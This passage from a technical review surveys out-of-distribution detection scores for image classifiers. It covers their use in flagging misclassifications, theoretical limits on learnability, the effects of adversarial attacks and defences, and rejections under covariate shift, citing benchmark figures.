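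That comparison favors the shortlist, because an engineer without OOD images wouldn't know which of the eight scores was best. A fairer comparison is with eight scores chosen at random, which gives a reduction of 36% on near-OOD data and 65% on far-OOD data. On 47 ImageNet networks and on fine-tuned vision transformers, the recommended shortlists were no better than random ones. For now, the method works only between similar convolutional networks.

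The best score on small images may not be the best on ImageNet. Mahalanobis++ was rarely in the leading group in the small-image tests, although it beat the plain Mahalanobis score in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13. On ImageNet, it was the best score in 34% of comparisons, more often than any other, which agrees with its strong results in Lee and Kang's test.

### Known classes that the classifier gets wrong

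A user may also want a warning when the classifier mistakes a cat for a dog. Neither ORA's main tests nor Lee and Kang's measure this, because they only check how well a score separates ID images from OOD images.

The usual measure of how well a score detects mistakes is the area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC. The evaluator accepts inputs one at a time, from highest score to lowest, and records the share of errors among the accepted inputs at each step. AURC is the average of these shares, so lower is better. Suppose a classifier is wrong on one of four images, and that image has the third-highest score. The shares are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and their average is 0.146. If the wrong image had the lowest score, AURC would be 0.063. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also use a variant, AUGRC, which divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs rather than the number of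 accepted inputs.

By these measures, GEN and MSP most consistently performed best on misclassified ID images for both VGG-13 and the vision transformer. This is expected, because an image that the classifier can't clearly assign to one of two known classes has a low MSP even when its feature lies well within the training data.

ORA is less directly suited to this task because its largest angle usually comes from one of the least likely classes, not the runner-up. How well it detects real mistakes is an open question.

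Li and colleagues mixed ID and OOD images and counted an acceptance as an error if the image was OOD or the classifier had misclassified it. They also paired MSP with a second score, accepting an image only if both scores exceeded their thresholds. The table gives AURC on ImageNet for DeiT-B, a vision transformer.

| Score | Alone, near-OOD | Alone, far-OOD | With MSP, near-OOD | With MSP, far-OOD |
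|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.241 | 0.098 | – | – |
| Energy | 0.356 | 0.214 | 0.241 | 0.098 |
| ViM | 0.300 | 0.140 | 0.232 | 0.082 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.261 | 0.103 | 0.229 | 0.079 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.252 | 0.099 | 0.226 | 0.077 |

Used alone, MSP generally beats the other four scores here, although distance-based scores often beat it when the only task is to detect OOD images. An exception is CIFAR-100 mixed with far-OOD images, where Energy and nearest neighbours both did better, with an AURC of about 0.35 against 0.37 for MSP.

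Combining MSP with the Mahalanobis score lowered AURC by 21% with far-OOD images but only 6% with near-OOD images. Adding Energy to MSP made almost no difference, presumably because both use the same logits. These gains are optimistic because Li and colleagues selected the best pair of thresholds on the test images at each level of coverage, so adding a second score could never make the result worse.

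They also ran a stricter test with MSP and ReAct on CIFAR-100, choosing the thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data and then testing on MNIST digits. They measured F1, which combines the share of accepted images that are ID and correctly classified with the share of all ID images that are accepted and correctly classified. F1 was 24.4% for MSP, 24.9% for ReAct and 26.0% for the two together. With the best thresholds for MNIST, the pair would have reached 31.9%. Choosing the thresholds on CIFAR-10 therefore lowered the pair's F1 by 5.9 points, while adding MSP to ReAct raised it by only 1.1.

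## Inputs that these scores cannot flag

Confidence, distance and angle scores are all calculated from what a trained classifier computes for an input. If an unfamiliar object produces the same feature as a familiar one, no formula applied to that feature can separate the two. Suppose that in the network for cats, dogs and horses, photographs of a lorry and a cat both produce the feature (3, 1). Both photographs then have an MSP of 98.2%, an fDBD score of 0.79 and an ORA score of 131.6°. This limit is stricter than ORA's inability to separate features along the same ray from the ID mean, where a distance score can still help.

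### The wrong-questions argument

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of their ICML position paper, argues that such failures follow from how classifiers are trained. Training rewards features that separate the known classes. A network trained only to tell cars from trucks need not learn what distinguishes either from a dog. If a dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars, the network confidently classifies it as a truck.

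On this view, the user wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution, but each family of scores measures something else. Distance-based scores measure whether the input's feature is far from the training features, and confidence-based scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose. The argument applies equally to angles, since ORA measures how a feature lies relative to the decision boundaries and the ID mean, and the feature of a dog image can lie exactly where the features of truck images do.

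Li, Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplane, cat and truck) and then tested it on images of dogs. It classified the known classes with 95% accuracy, but the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. In a second experiment, a small network trained on automobiles and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

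Training on two or three classes does little to make a network learn varied features, so these are extreme cases. ImageNet networks do better but still perform poorly. MSP's FPR95 averaged 66.5% across 14 of them and three OOD datasets. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR95 was 83.2% for a ResNet-18 and 56.2% for ViT-G/14, a very large transformer pretrained on images from the internet.

Confidence can also be low on in-distribution images. Some ImageNet photographs show several known classes, so the classifier is unsure which label to give. When Li, Lu and colleagues used only these as the in-distribution images, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was about 60%. In another of their examples, confidence-based scores did no better than guessing on the "striped" pictures in Textures. This example is less convincing because those pictures often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class, so some of the confidence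 is justified.

### Missing information and unknown directions

To find out how much of the error comes from the features themselves, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate ID from OOD features, using labelled examples of both, which no real detector has. They call this "oracle" classifier's error irreducible, and on ImageNet-OOD it was still over 5% for ViT-G/14. "Irreducible" is a little too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot.

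The remaining error occurs because fitting a detector on ID data can't identify which directions matter, even though the features contain the necessary information. Li, Lu and colleagues reduced the features to between 32 and 256 main directions, choosing the number that worked best on the OOD dataset under test. This raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But on a small vision transformer, the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Lee and Kang had the same problem when their fitted detectors did poorly on unseen datasets.

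Adding an "anything else" class during training doesn't solve this problem. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.

Higher classification accuracy doesn't necessarily improve detection either. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks and found that average detection performance first rose with classification accuracy and then fell. Some training recipes that raise accuracy, such as CutMix, compressed the features and increased the overlap between ID and OOD images. ResNet-50 V2, on which ORA did worse than MSP, may have been trained with TorchVision 2, one of the recipes the paper names. But Mahalanobis++ did better on V2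 than on V1, so V2's features still held some useful information.

The problem is worst when known and unknown classes come from the same narrow domain, with the same kind of camera or scanner and the same visual style. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) held out classes from eight such domains. The nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR95 of 70.3% after ordinary training and 64.7% after supervised contrastive training. The paper proposes a training method that improves these results but still describes this kind of detection as largely unsolved.

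### Detection can be useful without being perfect

A detector can be worth having even if it misses many OOD inputs. With an FPR95 of 66.5%, MSP detects about a third of them while rejecting 5% of ID inputs. That may be a worthwhile trade-off for a clinic that would otherwise detect no OOD inputs.

Detection can also work much better than the wrong-questions argument might suggest. *Decodable but Not Detectable* removed one class at a time from the training data of a document classifier and tested whether detectors could flag the missing class. For memos, résumés, forms and scientific papers, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC between 86% and 94%. Their features were different enough to notice even though the classifier had not trained on them. In the same paper, detection failed when the missing class was a newsgroup about Mac hardware. Every detector fitted only on ID data had an AUROC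 between 51% and 60%, while a classifier trained with labels reached 88%.

The reply refutes the claim that these scores are useless, but it doesn't show that an accepted input is safe. Suppose 1% of a clinic's inputs are OOD and MSP runs with an FPR95 of 66.5%. About 0.7% of the inputs it accepts are still OOD, so acceptance gives the clinic very little information. The clinic also can't know in advance whether its next unfamiliar condition will behave like the memos or like the Mac newsgroup.

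### What a detector can learn from ID data

Learning theory makes this uncertainty precise. A task is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if an algorithm, given enough training data, almost always gets close to the best possible result for its type of model, for every distribution the problem allows. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) derived a condition that any learnable version of OOD detection must satisfy, and used it to prove that detection isn't learnable in several settings.

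Learning can fail even in a simple case. Suppose each input is a single number, ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all test inputs are OOD. If the OOD inputs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the best detector rejects everything above 0.5 and is wrong 25% of the time. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 instead, the best detector rejects everything below 0.5 and has the same error rate. The ID data are identical in both cases, so a detector fitted on ID data alone has to use the same rule in both. Any such rule has an average error of 50% over the two cases, and more ID examples would not change that.

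The difficulty disappears if OOD inputs never fall between 0 and 1, because a detector then only has to learn the range of the ID data. Fang and colleagues likewise note that some conditions behind the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and they give necessary and sufficient conditions for learning in some practical settings.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) distinguish uniform learnability, which requires one amount of training data to be enough in every case, from non-uniform learnability, which lets the amount vary. For example, detecting OOD inputs just above 1 requires a more precise estimate of the ID range than detecting OOD inputs near 2, so a single amount of data may not be enough for every gap between ID and OOD inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri show that several negative results become positive when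 only non-uniform learnability is required.

The success of a score such as ORA always depends on an assumption about OOD inputs, which for ORA is that they produce smaller relative angles than ID inputs do. ID data can be used to estimate the mean and set the threshold, but they can't show whether that assumption is true.

### Closeness to a class is not enough

Many scores treat closeness to a known class as evidence that an input is ID. In *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wang and Xiao (2026) tested whether ID features respond more strongly than OOD features when each is pulled towards the classes it resembles. They scaled features to length one, let stored training features pull each new feature along a path, and recorded its highest similarity to any class at any point on that path.

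By construction, no input's score can fall, but detection can still get worse. Suppose an ID image scores 0.80 and an OOD image 0.78. If the attraction raises them to 0.85 and 0.90, both look more familiar and their order is now wrong. Wang and Xiao show that, without ties,

change in AUROC = share of pairs corrected − share of pairs spoiled,

where each pair consists of one ID and one OOD input. In their experiments, a rule that raised AUROC on a validation set lowered it consistently on other benchmarks. This happened even when no feature changed the class it matched best.

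They also prove, more generally, that if two scores rank even one pair of inputs differently, there are ID and OOD distributions for which the first score is better and others for which the second is. In the network for cats, dogs and horses, MaxLogit ranks the features (10, 8) above (3, 1), and ORA does the opposite. If every ID image produced (10, 8) and every OOD image (3, 1), MaxLogit would have an AUROC of 100% and ORA 0%. These results would be reversed if the ID images produced (3, 1) and the OOD images (10, 8). Real data are never this simple, but the theorem implies that no score is best for every possible kind of OOD input.

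### Deliberate attacks

An attacker can look for inputs that a detector gets wrong. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole network and can compute how each pixel affects a score. Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes the pixels in many small steps, each in the direction that most helps the attack, and keeps every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. The changes are often too small for a person to notice.

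In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) used PGD to make OOD images look in-distribution to ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over six OOD datasets. The column headings give the largest change to any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Score | Change of 2 | Change of 4 | Change of 8 |
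|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 57.8 | 25.1 | 3.8 |
| Energy | 55.2 | 22.9 | 3.2 |
| GEN | 56.9 | 24.1 | 3.5 |
| ODIN | 52.6 | 25.9 | 5.6 |
| fDBD | 69.5 | 43.5 | 17.9 |

With a change of 8, MSP, Energy, GEN and ODIN nearly always rank the attacked OOD image above the ID image. fDBD does somewhat better, but it still ranks the attacked image higher in about 82% of pairs and accepts 99.6% of attacked images at the usual threshold. Its advantage is smaller on CIFAR-100, where its AUROC is 11.0% against 5.7% for MSP. The attack can also make ID images look OOD, which could flood a reviewer with false alarms.

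As a defence, Stoica and colleagues add random noise to 25 copies of each image, take the median score, and give a bonus to confidently classified images whose score barely changes. This raised fDBD's AUROC under the strongest attack from 17.9% to 58.8%, which is still not far above guessing. More noise gives more protection but makes detection worse on unattacked images. For GEN, going from light noise to the recommended amount raised the AUROC under the strongest attack from 18.9% to 54.3%, but lowered it on unattacked images from 91.2% to 84.7%.

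*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) had already shown this weakness in a detector that combined ODIN with training on outliers. Attacks raised the detector's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 4.2% to 99.0%.

A different kind of attack targets the classifier by altering a picture of a known class until the network gives it a wrong label. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested whether 16 detectors flag such pictures. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, of six of them on an ImageNet ResNet-50. DeepFool is an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label.

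| Score | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 4.1 | 60.8 |
| Energy | 0.1 | 63.8 |
| ViM | 5.2 | 59.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 55.7 | 58.1 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 95.2 | 65.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.95 | 49.2 |

PGD continues to alter an image after the predicted label has changed, so the network becomes extremely confident in the wrong class. As a result, the attacked images look more in-distribution than the originals under confidence-based scores. The Mahalanobis score detects almost all of these images but is no better than chance at detecting DeepFool images.

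Even its success against PGD may not hold when the attacker also tries to fool the detector, which this attack did not do. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) shows this effect for a score that measures how stable the classifier's decision is when the image changes slightly. Against an ordinary PGD attack with a pixel change of 4, this score had an AUROC of 80%, compared with 10.5% for MSP. When the attack also targeted the score, its AUROC fell to 9%.

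Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag attacked images of known classes. Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, count such flags as false alarms and train a network on attacked images so that a detector can still tell them from OOD images. But a user who receives a wrong label for an attacked image would welcome a warning.

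Neither Stoica and colleagues nor Lorenz and colleagues tested ORA or a cosine to class directions, and ORA appears to be untested under attack. The most similar scores that have been tested are fDBD, which becomes a cosine score under full neural collapse, and the nearest-neighbour score, which depends only on angles when features have length one. There is little reason to expect ORA to be safe, because an attacker can compute its gradient as easily as fDBD's and has to enlarge only one of the 999 angles on ImageNet to raise the score.

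### Correct answers that a detector rejects

A detector can also fail by rejecting inputs that the classifier would get right. Fog, noise or a new camera changes how known objects look, which can lower their scores even when a good classifier still recognises them. Suppose ID scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold accepts 95% of clean images. If fog lowers every score by one standard deviation, the detector rejects 26% of ID images instead of 5%, and a drop of two standard deviations raises this to 64%.

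ORA can fall even when fog leaves the predicted class and its probability unchanged. This happens if the feature moves parallel to the boundary, away from the mean, as in the earlier two-class example.

In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much covariate shift can harm detection by applying 15 kinds of severe corruption, such as noise and blur, to both ImageNet and OOD images. Detectors that rely on stored training statistics, such as the Mahalanobis score, ViM and nearest neighbours, fell to an AUROC of about 50%, so they separated corrupted ID images from corrupted OOD images no better than chance. The result doesn't show how many correctly classified images a fixed threshold would reject, but a detector at chance level has to reject ID images as often as OOD ones. The comparison did not include ORA, which also depends on a training statistic,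 the ID mean.

The features still contained the information needed to separate ID from OOD images. Lee and colleagues used the true labels to draw a line from the average OOD feature to the average ID feature, and position along that line separated the two groups well under every corruption. Their method, DART, estimates the two averages from the incoming images and updates them as conditions change. On corrupted ImageNet data, its AUROC was at least 9 points higher than the other detectors'. But DART divides each batch into two groups, and the main tests used equal numbers of ID and OOD images. If a batch contained no OOD images, DART might still divide it and wrongly flag some ID images as OOD.

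Li, Lu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to be unsure about outliers. It became better at detecting most kinds of new class, but its accuracy on known classes in unfamiliar conditions fell by more than 10%. They suggest deciding first whether the system should flag a changed input or handle it correctly. This choice matters in one of their own language experiments, where a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted 95.6% of sentence pairs based on image captions. They count this as a detection failure, but the same three answers (entailment, contradiction and neutral) apply to those pairs, so users would want the model to accept any pair it answers correctly.
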